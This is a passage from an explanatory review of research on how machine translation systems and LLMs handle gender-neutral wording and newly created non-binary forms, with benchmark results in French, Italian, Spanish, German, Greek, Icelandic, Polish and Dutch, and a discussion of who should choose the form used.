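BLEU compares wording, so a translation that avoided gender by rephrasing would also score lower. Jourdan and colleagues therefore searched the translations of the 806 inclusive sentences for specific words and endings, such as "iel", "lea" and "-ien.ne".

They did this for four prompts. The *baseline* prompt only asked for a translation. The *moral* prompt added that the model was free of gender bias and "LGBTQA+ friendly". The *linguistic* prompt listed inclusive French forms, and the fourth combined the moral and linguistic prompts. The table shows how many of the 806 translations contained at least one inclusive form.

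| Model | Baseline | Moral | Linguistic | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5 | 9 | 29 | 49 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 4 | 10 | 42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 19 | 12 | 86 |

The best result, 86 of 806, is only 11%. But 310 of the 806 sentences are ambiguous, so the English doesn't show which answer the test expects. For example, "An engineer works at an industrial site" appears three times, once with a masculine answer, once with a feminine one and once with an inclusive one. If all 86 successes came from the other 496 sentences, the rate for those would be 17%.

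The ambiguous sentences do not explain the lower BLEU scores, however. Across the four models, inclusive translations scored 6 points below masculine ones when the English had no clue to gender. The gap was largest, at 14 points, when a clue near the job title pointed most clearly to an inclusive form.

The wording of the linguistic prompt also limited the results. It told models to apply inclusive forms "only if explicitly requested", and a singular "they" is hardly an explicit request, so a model that followed the prompt literally would have avoided those forms. Jourdan and colleagues also told the models to use the masculine or feminine otherwise, because without that instruction the models tended to make every sentence neutral. This suggests that the models could produce neutral forms but had trouble judging when to use them, so 86 is a poor estimate of what Llama 3.3 could do with a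 clearer request.

The counts are approximate. A translation needed only one inclusive word to count as a success, so it could pass even if it combined "iel" with a masculine job title. But the published search list has "un.e" with a full stop, while the prompt suggested "un·e" with a raised dot, so an exact search would have missed translations that copied the prompt's spelling.

To see what the models produced instead, the researchers examined 246 sentences in which "they" referred to one person. Mistral and Llama 3.1 almost always translated it as plural, whatever the prompt. Gemma did so about half the time when "they" was near the job title and more than 80% of the time when it was far away. A long gap seems to make it harder to connect "they" with a single person.

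Llama 3.3 also favoured the plural at first. In the shorter texts, the linguistic prompt moved it towards "il" or "elle", and the combined prompt produced "iel" more often. Neither prompt helped with the longer texts. A plural reading was reasonable in some sentences, but Jourdan and colleagues say these were a minority.

Prompting also worsened the representation of women in Mistral and Llama 3.3, where the additional instructions reduced the share of feminine job titles without producing any inclusive ones that the researchers' software could detect. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and progress on English pronouns since then suggests that stronger models might do better on this test.

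### How non-binary people rate the harm

Dev and colleagues surveyed 19 non-binary people, a small and mostly white sample, about three language technologies: translation, *named entity recognition* (finding the names of people and organisations in a text) and *coreference resolution* (working out whom a pronoun refers to). Respondents tried a demonstration of each, rated the severity of possible harms from 1 (no impact on lives) to 5 (significantly hinders lives), and ranked the three technologies against each other.

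The averages below are calculated from the published percentages. Between 14 and 17 people answered each rating question.

| Technology | Representational harm, average | Allocational harm, average | Ranked worst for representational harm | Ranked worst for allocational harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 3.7 | 3.5 | 42% | 37% |
| Coreference resolution | 3.4 | 3.3 | 32% | 21% |
| Named entity recognition | 2.9 | 3.1 | 21% | 32% |

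Translation came out worst on every measure, but by small margins. Eight respondents (42%) ranked it worst for representational harm, while four ranked it the least harmful of the three tasks. The published description of the translation task mentions misgendering and the exclusion of non-binary people, while the other two descriptions mention no harms. If respondents saw that wording, it may have raised their ratings.

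Some of the harms respondents named were observable errors. Google Translate turned the French for "she and her wife got married yesterday" into "she and his wife", and systems often translated the neutral Swedish pronoun "hen" as "him" or "her". One respondent gave the example of "kathoey", an accepted Thai word for trans people, and said being called its English translation, "ladyboy", would be extremely offensive.

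Survey respondents also described other possible harms. If a medical translation used masculine terms, a non-binary patient might be prescribed a drug without being asked about pregnancy. Mistranslated evidence might lead to a refused visa or a wrongful conviction. The survey asked what could happen, so these answers identify risks worth investigating but do not show how often they occur.

Dev and colleagues also proposed a cycle through which language technology could make erasure worse:

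1. Models learn from text that mostly treats gender as binary, and their output misgenders non-binary people or leaves them out.
2. People treat this output as a reliable picture of the world.
3. Writers absorb the picture and stereotype non-binary characters or omit them, and other models learn the same patterns.
4. The new text adds to the erasure, and the cycle begins again.

The word counts, the BERT experiments and the translation tests support the first step well. The later steps are conjecture when applied to translation. Dev and colleagues cite related research on media and stereotypes, but they did not measure whether readers trust such output, whether it changes what writers produce or whether erasure grows over time. Testing those steps would require studying people who read translated text and tracking that text into new training data.

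## Does gender-neutral translation represent non-binary people?

Gender-neutral translation can avoid misgendering non-binary people, but it rarely shows readers that anyone in the text is non-binary. It also remains hard to automate. In the first systematic test across several languages, models usually identified which sentences needed neutral wording but still often translated them with gendered forms.

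### How neutral wording works

In *Towards Gender-Inclusive Machine Translation*, Piergentili (2026) sets out three rules for when a translation should be neutral:

1. It should not express a gender that the source does not give.
2. It should express a gender that the source does give, through words such as "she", "Mr" or "wife".
3. It should not carry over masculine words that mean everyone, as in "Earth was pristine before men appeared".

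Piergentili also collected techniques from 30 sets of institutional guidelines, half of them English and half Italian. The table shows how some of the main techniques work in Italian.

| Technique | Gendered | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| A word with one form for everyone | professore (male teacher) | docente (teacher) |
| A collective noun | i professori (the teachers) | il personale docente (the teaching staff) |
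| A "person" phrase | i pescatori (the fishermen) | le persone che pescavano (the people who were fishing) |
| A relative pronoun | gli scrittori (the writers) | chi scrive (those who write) |
| A passive | il candidato deve firmare il modulo (the candidate must sign the form) | il modulo va firmato (the form must be signed) |

The same sentence can have many neutral versions. For each language, three professional translators independently rewrote the subject of "Pensioners are in favour of strengthening criminal law". The sentence comes from the European Parliament's proceedings, whose translations use masculine forms.

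| Language | Original translation | Neutral versions |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | I pensionati | Le persone pensionate (pensioned people); chi percepisce una pensione (those receiving a pension); le persone in pensione (retired people) |
| Spanish | Los pensionistas | Hay pensionistas que … (there are pensioners who …); quienes reciben pensiones (those receiving pensions); las personas pensionistas (pensioned people) |
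| German | Die Rentner | Die Menschen in Rente (people in retirement); die Personen im Ruhestand (persons in retirement); pensionierte Menschen (pensioned people) |

Some of these versions are less precise than the original. "Hay pensionistas que están a favor" means only that some pensioners are in favour, whereas the English sentence is about pensioners in general. Piergentili gives another example, where a machine translated "rapporteur" as "chi ha redatto la relazione" (who wrote the report). A rapporteur is responsible for presenting a report and may not have written it.

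Neutral versions also tend to be longer. Piergentili measured this in GeNTE, a set of 1,500 English sentences from the parliament's proceedings with both gendered and neutral Italian translations. For sentences that do not reveal anyone's gender, the neutral translations averaged 26.95 words and the gendered ones 24.66, a difference of about 9%.

Family words are especially difficult to neutralise. Italian has no neutral word for someone's child, so a translator would need a phrase such as "persona che si è concepita o adottata" (person whom one conceived or adopted). When three translators tried to neutralise a sentence about a woman whose sister was a Commissioner, two gave up. The third wrote that the woman was closely related to a member of the Commission, which omits that the relative is her sister.

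Replacing the noun may not be enough either. "Il professore è tenuto a rispondere" (the teacher must answer) can become "L'insegnante è tenuto a rispondere". "Insegnante" can refer to a teacher of any gender, but "tenuto" is still masculine.

### Testing models in four languages

Without instructions to do so, translation systems almost never produce neutral wording in Italian. Piergentili had Amazon Translate, DeepL and GPT-4 translate ambiguous sentences from GeNTE, and only about 3% of their translations were even partly neutral. When the prompt included three worked examples, 65% to 70% of GPT-4's translations were fully neutral and another 15% were partly neutral. GPT-4 did equally well on words that were not in the examples, so it was not simply copying replacements from them.

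Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, extended GeNTE to Spanish, German and Greek. Their test set, mGeNTE, contains 1,500 sentences for each of the four language pairs, or 6,000 in total. Each set of 1,500 has two halves:

- **Ambiguous sentences (750).** Nothing in the English reveals anyone's gender, so the translation should be neutral.
- **Gendered sentences (750).** The English contains a clue such as "he", "her" or "Mrs", so the translation should be masculine or feminine.

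The researchers changed some sentences about men into sentences about women to balance the second half. They also edited sentences that mention several people so that everyone in a sentence needs the same kind of form. This makes scoring easier, but ordinary text is often more complicated.

They tested five open models with 8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Every prompt explained the task and gave four worked examples, two gendered and two neutral. The models had to label each English sentence "gendered" or "neutral" before translating it. One of the four prompt set-ups added nothing else. The others added a sentence telling the model that it specialised in gender-neutral language, a list of guidelines, or both. The guidelines recommended neutral synonyms, collective nouns and rephrasing, and told models to avoid newly created endings and paired masculine and feminine forms.

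Scoring the translations was difficult because a sentence rarely has only one right translation. When three translators neutralised the same 200 sentences, they all produced the same wording in only 9% to 15% of cases, depending on the language. Metrics that compare wording are therefore unsuitable, and some other quality metrics give higher scores to masculine forms.

Savoldi and colleagues instead used GPT-4o as a judge, adapting a method from Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-as-a-judge Approach for Scalable Gender-Neutral Translation Evaluation*. The judge works in four steps:

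1. It finds every phrase in the translation that refers to a person.
2. It labels each phrase masculine, feminine or neutral, by what the phrase conveys about people and not by its grammatical gender. "Le persone pensionate" therefore counts as neutral, although "persone" is a feminine noun.
3. It checks whether the English supports any masculine or feminine phrase. A name alone does not count as a clue.
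4. It labels the whole translation neutral, correctly gendered or wrongly gendered. One gendered phrase is enough to stop a translation from counting as neutral.

GPT-4o correctly classified 92% of 1,000 translations that people had already labelled as gendered or neutral. Its accuracy was 96% in Spanish, 92% in Italian and 89% in both German and Greek. That is accurate enough to detect large differences between models, but GPT-4o's errors could account for a gap of a few points.

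### Models recognise neutrality better than they produce it

The models were good at the labelling task. The table gives their scores across all prompt set-ups as the average *F*1 for the two labels, where 1 is perfect. The German score for Qwen 2.5 is an estimate based on its average.

| Model | Italian | Spanish | German | Greek | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
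| Gemma 2 9B | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.92 | 0.92 | about 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Phi 4 14B | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

These scores measure only whether a model recognised that a sentence was ambiguous, and its translation could still be masculine. All five models reliably translated the gendered sentences with the right gender, but they were much less accurate on the ambiguous ones. The paper shows those accuracies in charts but doesn't give the figures. Italian and Greek had the lowest rates of neutral translation. Qwen 2.5 did best overall, followed by Llama 3.3 in Italian and Spanish and by Phi 4 in German and Greek.

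The models' general translation quality was also lowest in Greek. Low quality cannot explain the result for Italian, where general quality was about as high as in Spanish. Savoldi and colleagues suggest that German may have benefited from wider use of inclusive language, but they did not test this.

Models almost always produced a gendered translation for sentences they labelled "gendered", but often failed to produce a neutral one for those they labelled "neutral". In many cases, the "neutral" label matched the translation less than half the time. Only Qwen 2.5 in Spanish and German, and Phi 4 in German, were more consistent.

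Neutral translation was most accurate when the prompt included both the guidelines and the statement about specialising in neutral language, and least accurate when it included neither. Larger models gained more from these additions, and without them Llama 3.3 did no better than the small models. All five models date from 2024, so newer models may have narrowed the gap.

To find out why the labels and translations disagreed, the researchers measured which parts of the prompt contributed most to Qwen 2.5's output. They used a technique called *attribution*, which gives every input token a score:

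Score = |**e** · ∇*L*|

Here **e** is the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model, and *L* is the sum of the model's raw scores for the output tokens being studied, either the label or the whole translation. The gradient, ∇*L*, shows how *L* would change if the numbers in **e** changed slightly. A token with a high score therefore contributed strongly to that output. The researchers then counted how often each part of the prompt appeared among the ten highest-scoring tokens.

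The explanation of the task had the most influence on the model's choice of label. The English sentence contributed surprisingly little, although words such as "he" and "her" often ranked highly when they were present. Savoldi and colleagues conclude that the model labels a sentence "gendered" if it contains such a word and otherwise defaults to "neutral". If so, it would probably also label "Sam is non-binary and a nurse" as neutral, as if Sam's gender were not stated.

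Apart from the English sentence, which the researchers excluded because it always dominated, the guidelines and the neutral worked examples contributed most to the translation. The model's own "neutral" label contributed about equally whether the translation turned out neutral or gendered, so the label did not predict a neutral translation. This result comes from one model with one prompt, and attribution cannot show what would have happened if the label had been different.

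### Changing the model directly

Another approach is to change the model's internal calculations and observe the result. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) looked for *neurons*, small units inside a model, that respond mainly to feminine, masculine or neutral wording. It recorded how active each neuron was while two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, processed English sentences of all three kinds.

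They combined three measures of how strongly a neuron prefers one kind of sentence. One is the standardised difference between two averages:

*d* = (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) / √((*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²) / 2)

For neutral wording, *μ*₁ is the neuron's average activity on neutral sentences and *μ*₂ is its average on all the others. The two *σ*² values are the variances of its activity within each group. In a made-up example with averages of 0.6 and 0.2 and both variances equal to 0.04, *d* is 0.4 / 0.2 = 2, a strong preference for neutral sentences.

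The researchers then asked the models to rewrite sentences in a chosen gender. To steer a model towards neutral wording, they switched off the neurons they had linked to masculine and feminine terms and left the neutral ones active. The intervention works if masculine and feminine terms become rarer and neutral terms do not. You and colleagues report that their method controlled gender more precisely than two earlier ones, producing fewer words from the two categories that were not requested. On the larger of their two sets of sentences, the neurons they identified were concentrated in the first three layers of both models.

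This method might eventually help a translation system produce neutral wording for sentences it has classified as needing it. But the experiment involved only English, where neutral wording usually takes fewer changes than in Spanish or Italian.

The neutral category also groups "they" with words such as "person" and "individual", so a model could pass the test without distinguishing a non-binary person from someone whose gender is unknown.

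### What a perfect score would not show

mGeNTE has a similar limitation. Its ambiguous half gives no one's gender, and everyone in its other half is a man or a woman. A system could get every sentence right and still call a known non-binary person "él".

Three example sentences show what neutral wording can and cannot do. The first Spanish translation is a professional version from mGeNTE, and the other two are invented.

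| English | Neutral Spanish | What a Spanish reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| "Pensioners are in favour …" | "Las personas pensionistas están a favor …" | Nothing about anyone's gender |
| "My colleague Robin says they love their job" | "Mi colega Robin dice que le encanta su trabajo" | Nothing about Robin's gender or pronouns |
| "Sam is non-binary and a nurse" | "Sam es una persona no binaria y profesional de enfermería" | Sam is non-binary |

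None of these translations misgenders anyone. The first includes non-binary pensioners on the same terms as everyone else and loses no information about gender from the English. The ambiguous half of mGeNTE tests this situation.

If Robin is non-binary and has chosen "they", the second sentence loses information in translation. The Spanish is short and natural, and it doesn't misgender Robin, but it would be equally correct for "he loves his job" or "she loves her job". A Spanish reader therefore can't tell that Robin uses "they", which is visible in the English.

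In the third sentence, the Spanish reader learns that Sam is non-binary only because the translation keeps the words "no binaria". The neutral phrase "profesional de enfermería" (nursing professional) avoids making Sam a man or a woman, but it doesn't show that Sam is non-binary. If the next sentence were "They are tired", a neutral translation could be "Siente cansancio" (feels tiredness), which doesn't show it either.

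Under Piergentili's second rule, a translation should express a gender that the source indicates. "Sam is non-binary" indicates one as clearly as "she" does, but mGeNTE applies the rule only to men and women. Its prompts also rule out the new word endings that some non-binary people use. This fits its purpose of testing neutral wording, but its scores therefore cannot show whether a system uses the forms a non-binary person has asked for.

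A test of isolated sentences also misses identities that a text states only once. If a story introduces Sam as non-binary and later calls Sam "the nurse", the later sentence looks ambiguous on its own. *Glitter* (Pranav, Hackenbuchner and colleagues, 2025) provides longer English passages with professional German translations in three gender-fair styles, including neutral rewording. These passages can be used to test whether a system uses the wider context.

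### Is it enough to avoid misgendering?

Neutral wording works without any information about the person. A hospital that translates "the nurses" as "el personal de enfermería" (the nursing staff) includes women, men and non-binary people, and nobody has to disclose their gender to get an accurate translation. But every word has to be neutral. In "L'insegnante è tenuto a rispondere", the noun is neutral, but the masculine "tenuto" still misgenders a teacher who does not use masculine forms.

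Institutions also accept neutral wording as standard language, though their reasons may have little to do with non-binary people. Piergentili found that their English guidelines mostly went beyond two genders, while the Italian ones tended to discuss only women and men. Likewise, the English version of the European Parliament's guidelines aimed at equality, while the Italian version aimed at equality between men and women.

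Many readers seem to like gender-neutral translations. In 2023, Piergentili showed 98 people who knew English and Italian seven sentences from EU documents, each with a gendered and a neutral translation. They preferred the neutral version in 42.5% of responses and the gendered one in 21%, and considered the two equivalent in the rest. Most were willing to accept longer sentences or a different style in formal texts. This is useful evidence that neutral wording is acceptable in official documents, but weak evidence about representation, because only one respondent described themselves as non-binary and the survey asked which translations people preferred.

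The main objection is that neutral wording hides an identity that a person may want others to see. Piergentili, whose research focuses mainly on neutral translation, accepts this point. Some people choose new forms to state openly who they are, and they cannot do that through wording that avoids gender. The translation about Robin could even count as erasure under Liu and colleagues' definition, because the English shows that Robin uses "they" and the Spanish omits this, though a translation with the pronoun "elle" could have kept it. The omission is still a much milder failure than calling Robin "él", which would replace Robin's identity with another one.

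Professional subtitlers have often made a character's non-binary identity visible. In a paper for the *4th Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies (GITT 2026)*, Joke Daems, Cynthia Van Hee and Alicia Van Muylem examined the Dutch subtitles for Cal, a non-binary character in the Netflix series *Sex Education*. The English dialogue refers to Cal with a form of "they" 36 times. The subtitlers used pronouns that Dutch speakers have adopted for non-binary people, such as "hen" and "die", in 81% of cases and neutral wording in the other 19%. The translation system ModernMT Lite used a plural pronoun 26 times, including all 19 times that "they" was the subject.

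The researchers then showed 77 people a 90-second clip with one of three sets of subtitles. Two used "hen" or "die" as the subject pronoun, and the third used the plural pronoun from the machine translation. Viewers considered the plural version the least suitable. None of the three versions avoided pronouns throughout, so the experiment does not show whether viewers would have found neutral wording more suitable than a non-binary pronoun.

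A neutrally worded translation can still state a person's identity when the source names it, as in Sam's case. For Robin, though, the pronoun is the only clue. A translator who added "no binaria" would be guessing, since some people who use "they" are not non-binary, and might also disclose something Robin had not.

Not every non-binary person wants a form that makes their gender visible. Some of the people whom Lauscher and colleagues surveyed preferred translations to avoid pronouns. For them, neutral wording is the right choice, not just a substitute for something better. Savoldi and colleagues describe neutral wording as a complement to new forms and do not recommend it for everyone.

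Neutral wording is therefore a sensible default when a person's preference is unknown, but not when someone has asked for "elle". Fairslator, a tool by Michal Měchura, already detects ambiguities in a source text, asks the user to resolve them and rewrites the translation accordingly. Translation software could similarly ask the user whether to use neutral wording or a new form for each person, if it can produce both.

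## Can translation systems use newly created non-binary forms?

LLMs can write new forms such as the Italian "-ə", but they did so unreliably in published tests. In the main Italian test, the best model got 59% of the target words right and also put the new ending on many words that didn't need it. Systems often miss clues that a person needs such a form, and the text rarely shows which of several competing forms that person prefers.

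### One sentence, two people

Suppose an English article describes Alex as non-binary and then continues, "Alex is the new director of the school, and Marta is an experienced teacher." Alex uses the schwa ("ə") in Italian. A correct translation would be:

"Alex è lə nuovə direttorə della scuola, e Marta è una maestra esperta."

| What the system must do | How it applies here | Example of failure |
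|---|---|---|
| Detect that someone needs a non-binary form | Connect Alex with the earlier word "non-binary" | "il nuovo direttore" |
| Choose a form | Use the schwa, which Alex prefers, and not the asterisk | "l* nuov* direttor*" |
| Apply it to every agreeing word | Change the article, the adjective and the noun | "il nuovo direttorə" |
| Leave other people alone | Keep the feminine for Marta | "unə maestrə espertə" |
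| Leave things alone | Keep "della scuola" (of the school), where the feminine has nothing to do with a person | "dellə scuolə" |

The article doesn't indicate that Alex prefers the schwa, so the system has to get that information from another source. A better model could do everything else in the table without help.

### Forming the words in Italian

Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Gender-Inclusive Machine Translation with Neomorphemes and Large Language Models*, tested whether models can produce newly created non-binary forms. Their test set, Neo-GATE, contains 841 English sentences with Italian translations, in which a linguist marked 2,479 words whose form depends on someone's gender. A placeholder replaces the gendered part of each word, so researchers can insert whichever form they want to test. Saunders and colleagues used similar placeholders in 2020, but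 to train a system.

This flexibility is useful because the new forms have no complete grammar. For example, writers have proposed both "lɜ" and "ɜ" for the plural "the". None of the guides the team consulted covered every preposition that merges with an article, so the team worked out the missing forms by analogy.

One English sentence in the set is "The department chair said they might hire new professors". The asterisk version of the Italian has four marked words:

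"L* direttor* del dipartimento ha detto che potrebbero assumere nuov* professor*."

The main scores are:

- Coverage = marked words that appear in any form / all marked words
- Accuracy = marked words with the new form / marked words that appear in any form
- Coverage-weighted accuracy = marked words with the new form / all marked words

Suppose a system translates the end of the sentence as "nuovi docenti" and gets the rest right. "Docenti" also means "teachers", but it isn't one of the marked words, so coverage is 3 out of 4, or 75%. "Nuovi" is masculine, so accuracy is 2 out of 3, or 67%. Coverage-weighted accuracy is 2 out of 4, or 50%.

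Another score, *mis-generation*, counts new endings on words outside the marked list. The table gives each model's coverage-weighted accuracy with and without worked examples in the prompt. The researchers tried both the schwa and the asterisk, and the middle column shows the better result.

| Model | No examples, asterisk | Best result with examples | Mis-generation in that best result |
|---|---|---|---|
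| GPT-4 | 42.6% | 58.8% | 46.9% |
| Mixtral | 13.4% | 49.0% | 84.3% |
| TowerInstruct | 0% | 13.4% | 28.2% |
| Llama 2 | 0.3% | 5.4% | 18.5% |

GPT-4 therefore produced about four new forms outside the marked words for every five correct ones. Some of these may be harmless, because a correct synonym with a new ending also counts as mis-generation. Others are errors. Mixtral translated "I hope the shaman can help us" as "Sperə che lə sciamanə possa aiutarci". "Lə sciamanə" is right, but "sperə" should be "spero" (I hope), a verb whose "-o" does not mark gender.

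Mixtral's accuracy reached 90% in one setting, but accuracy alone is misleading because a model that uses the new ending indiscriminately throughout a sentence will get many of the marked words right by chance.

The choice of prompt also involved a trade-off. GPT-4 scored 48%, with 26% mis-generation, when given eight examples that paired an English sentence with its asterisk version. When each example also included the masculine Italian, the score rose to 56%, but so did mis-generation, to 45%.

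TowerInstruct's zero probably reflects its public fine-tuning data, which contained "ə" only three times, always in English text, and never contained "ɜ" or the asterisk.

Neo-GATE cannot show whether a system detects who needs a new form, because its English sentences contain no clues to anyone's gender and the expected translation uses the new form for everyone. No sentence includes a person like Marta, who should keep feminine forms.

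### The Italian gender-fair generation task

*GFG* (Frenda, Piergentili and colleagues, 2024) includes Neo-GATE in a wider evaluation of LLMs in Italian. Models have to find gendered expressions in Italian text, rewrite them, and translate English into gender-fair Italian. The task uses the schwa for Neo-GATE's sentences and neutral wording for the others. It leaves out pairs such as "i professori e le professoresse" (the male and female professors).

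Its forms therefore include non-binary people without identifying them as non-binary. Frenda and colleagues classify the schwa, like neutral wording, as a way to hide gender. An Italian reader who sees "lə professorə" in such a translation can't tell whether the professor is non-binary or the writer doesn't know the professor's gender.

*Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025) reports results for Llama 3.1 70B, a newer model than those in the original Neo-GATE experiments. Of the Neo-GATE translations that the researchers analysed, 46% were fully inclusive, 26% were fully gendered and 28% were neither. The model did better when it only had to rewrite an Italian sentence, replacing the gendered endings with new ones in 64% of cases and keeping them in 6%. Translating therefore adds to the difficulty of forming the new endings.

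### Detecting who needs the form

*The GenderQueer Test Suite* (Friðriksdóttir, 2024) tested detection more directly by having 17 systems translate 331 short English texts into Icelandic. The texts state each person's gender, as in "This non-binary person is my neighbor. They are short. They are an adult." The preferred translation of the last two sentences is "Hán er lágvaxið. Hán er fullorðið."

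Non-binary Icelanders have used the pronoun "hán" since about 2010, and speakers almost never use it for men or women. It is the only new word in the translation, because the adjectives take existing neuter forms. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) also describes neuter agreement as a way to refer to a non-binary person in Icelandic, and adds that masculine job titles generally apply to everyone. A system therefore needs far fewer new forms in Icelandic than in Italian.

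Even so, the highest score for singular "they" was GPT-4's 40.5%. This score is hard to interpret. Of the 84 uses of singular "they", 36 refer to a man or a woman, as in "This woman is my neighbor. They are short", where the right answer is the Icelandic for "she". Systems also get half a point for a plural pronoun of the right gender, partly because some non-binary Icelanders use the plural "þau" for themselves. A system that always chose the right plural would therefore score 50%, more than GPT-4, without using any singular pronouns. Readers can't tell from the scores how often any system used "hán".

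The systems translated other parts of these texts much more accurately. When plural "they" referred to women, men or a mixed group, most of the LLMs almost always used the correct one of three Icelandic pronouns. Accuracy on LGBTQIA+ terms averaged about 70% across the systems. A system could translate "non-binary" correctly and still use the wrong pronoun for the person in the next sentence.

Longer German texts pose a similar problem. Of the 909 passages that Pranav and colleagues collected, 67 explicitly describe a group in English as including all genders, as in "Voters, which includes women and non-binary folks". Two systems given no special instructions used the masculine in 81% and 84% of these cases.

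The researchers then asked three models to use gender-fair German where appropriate. EuroLLM 9B kept using masculine or feminine forms for most people whose gender was ambiguous. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B often made the opposite mistake, using gender-fair forms for people whom the text identified as women or men. With the simplest prompt, Qwen used a masculine or feminine form in only 15% of the Wikipedia passages that contained a gender clue.

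All three models were also more likely to drop a person's gender in passages about LGBTQ+ topics, which can hurt the people that inclusive language is meant to help. Pranav and colleagues give the example of a system using "Patient*innen", a form for patients of any gender, for a group of transgender women. These women may have had to fight for recognition as women, which the translation takes away.

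One of the three German reference versions uses the new ending "-ens", as in "Kollegens" (colleagues). But the scores for the prompted models combine new forms with neutral wording and masculine-feminine pairs, so they do not measure how often a model produced "-ens".

### Can training teach the forms?

Polish provides the best evidence that a model can learn unfamiliar endings from examples. In *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning*, Wróblewska and Żuk (2025) trained several models on passages that people had rewritten in inclusive Polish. The training set for this rewriting task had 23,532 examples. For Bielik-11B, a Polish model, the *F*1 score for making the right changes rose from 0.5 to 68.7 out of 100. The model's accuracy on a general Polish exam fell by less than one percentage point.

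Translation from English was less successful. On a test set written entirely by people, every tuned version of Bielik had a lower BLEU score than the original model (34.3 at best, compared with 41.5). Wróblewska and Żuk point out that BLEU measures inclusive wording poorly, so the lower scores may partly reflect valid translations that differ from the reference.

The system does not produce forms specifically for non-binary people. About 78% of the changes in the rewriting data pair a masculine form with a feminine one, and the rest are feminine or neutral. Some pairs contain an asterisk, but unlike the German gender star, it only marks where the shared part of the word ends.

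The Polish notation can include a third ending. "Urzędni*k/czka/cze" (official) combines masculine "urzędnik", feminine "urzędniczka" and a possible non-binary form, "urzędnicze". Wróblewska and Żuk left out the third ending because Polish non-binary forms are not yet standard, and they accept that their system is therefore not fully inclusive. Neo-GATE suggests a way around this. Training sentences could also contain placeholders, which developers could fill with several competing forms without declaring any of them the standard.

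More recent models may need less training. In *Reasoning About Gender*, Di Natale, Schlutter and colleagues (2026) prompted models to translate 272 Italian sentences from legal and administrative texts into non-binary German. When the Italian had a masculine-feminine pair, DeepSeek-V3 produced a non-binary translation in 44.3% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, did so in 67.1%. Reasoning did not make the models more consistent within a sentence. The researchers counted neutral words such as "Lehrkraft" (teacher) as non-binary, so these percentages do not measure new forms alone.

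### Does machine output help human translators?

A translator could correct the gender forms by hand. In *Faster, but not less demanding*, Lardelli (2025) compared this kind of post-editing with translation from scratch. Twelve language professionals produced German versions of three English texts about non-binary actors. They used neutral wording for one text, inclusive characters such as the gender star for another, and a full set of new forms for the third. Lardelli recorded their screens, interviewed them afterwards and analysed the translations.

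Post-editing was usually faster, but participants generally found both methods demanding. Lardelli found no significant differences in the translation process, and the number of mistakes in gender-fair language differed only in part. So machine output seems to save time without making the gender-fair part of the job easier. This may be because the software supplies most of the ordinary wording, while the translator still has to find and change every word that refers to the non-binary person. But with only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a real difference in effort or mistakes.

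Some of the effort may come from unfamiliarity. In a keynote summary for the *4th Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies (GITT 2026)*, the linguist Sofie Decock describes a study in which training in non-binary language significantly improved interpreters' fluency and accuracy. Interpreting differs from translating, but translators might benefit from similar training.

### Who should choose the form?

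Professionals don't always agree on a form, even for one person. In *Sex Education*, 19 lines of the English use "they" as the subject for Cal, a non-binary character. The Dutch subtitles use "hen" in 12 of those lines, "die" in four, and no pronoun in the other three.

Most Dutch readers prefer "die" as a subject pronoun, according to earlier research that Daems and colleagues cite in the *GITT 2026* proceedings. Readers found "hen" more awkward as a subject, unless they knew that the person was non-binary and used non-binary pronouns. A short explanation in the text can therefore make a less familiar form easier to accept, which weakens the case for overriding someone's choice of pronoun to please readers.

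Four parties could make the choice:

- **The person described** has the strongest claim, because a wrong form misgenders them. But they may not speak the target language or have a preference in it. Someone who uses "they" in English has not thereby chosen between the Italian schwa and the asterisk.
- **The user** may know the person and their wishes, but may also guess or disregard them.
- **The publisher** needs consistency and may have legal obligations. Di Natale and colleagues note that style guides, organisational policies or shared conventions usually determine which gender-fair strategy a text uses. In South Tyrol, a bilingual part of Italy, translators of official documents also have to follow existing regulations.
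- **The system** usually knows least. It can apply a default, but a name or a voice is not good evidence of what someone wants.

It is reasonable to use the form a person asks for, and to let the publisher choose when nobody knows the person's wishes. But the publisher may be unable to use the requested form, for example under the French bans on inclusive writing in official texts. Neutral wording is then a better fallback than the masculine, because it at least avoids misgendering the person.

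Non-binary people can also influence these decisions before a system exists. In a participatory study by Dagmar Gromann and colleagues, published in the *Proceedings of the First Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies* (2023), non-binary people and translators helped set requirements for machine translation. This approach can reveal preferences that text data would not. For example, members of Iceland's queer community advised on terminology for the GenderQueer test, which gives only half a point for "transkona" (trans woman) written as one word. Many trans people in Iceland consider the compound inappropriate, and the preferred form is "trans kona". A system that learned only the more frequent spelling might not reflect this preference.

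However, participation cannot produce one form that suits everyone. Respondents to Lauscher and colleagues' survey disagreed even about whether software should translate, copy or avoid their pronouns. Software therefore also needs a way to record individual choices.

### A setting, a glossary or a question

Each of three common software features could record a choice, and they suit different situations.

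| Feature | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| User setting | Texts in which users write about themselves | It says nothing about anyone else |
| Glossary entry | People who appear often, such as a hospital's staff | It creates a lasting record about a named person |
| Question to the user | Occasional texts about people the user knows | The user may not know the answer |

A user setting could make the software translate "I am tired" as "Sono stancə" every time. The software would still have to work out which sentences are about the user, since "I" in a quotation may refer to someone else.

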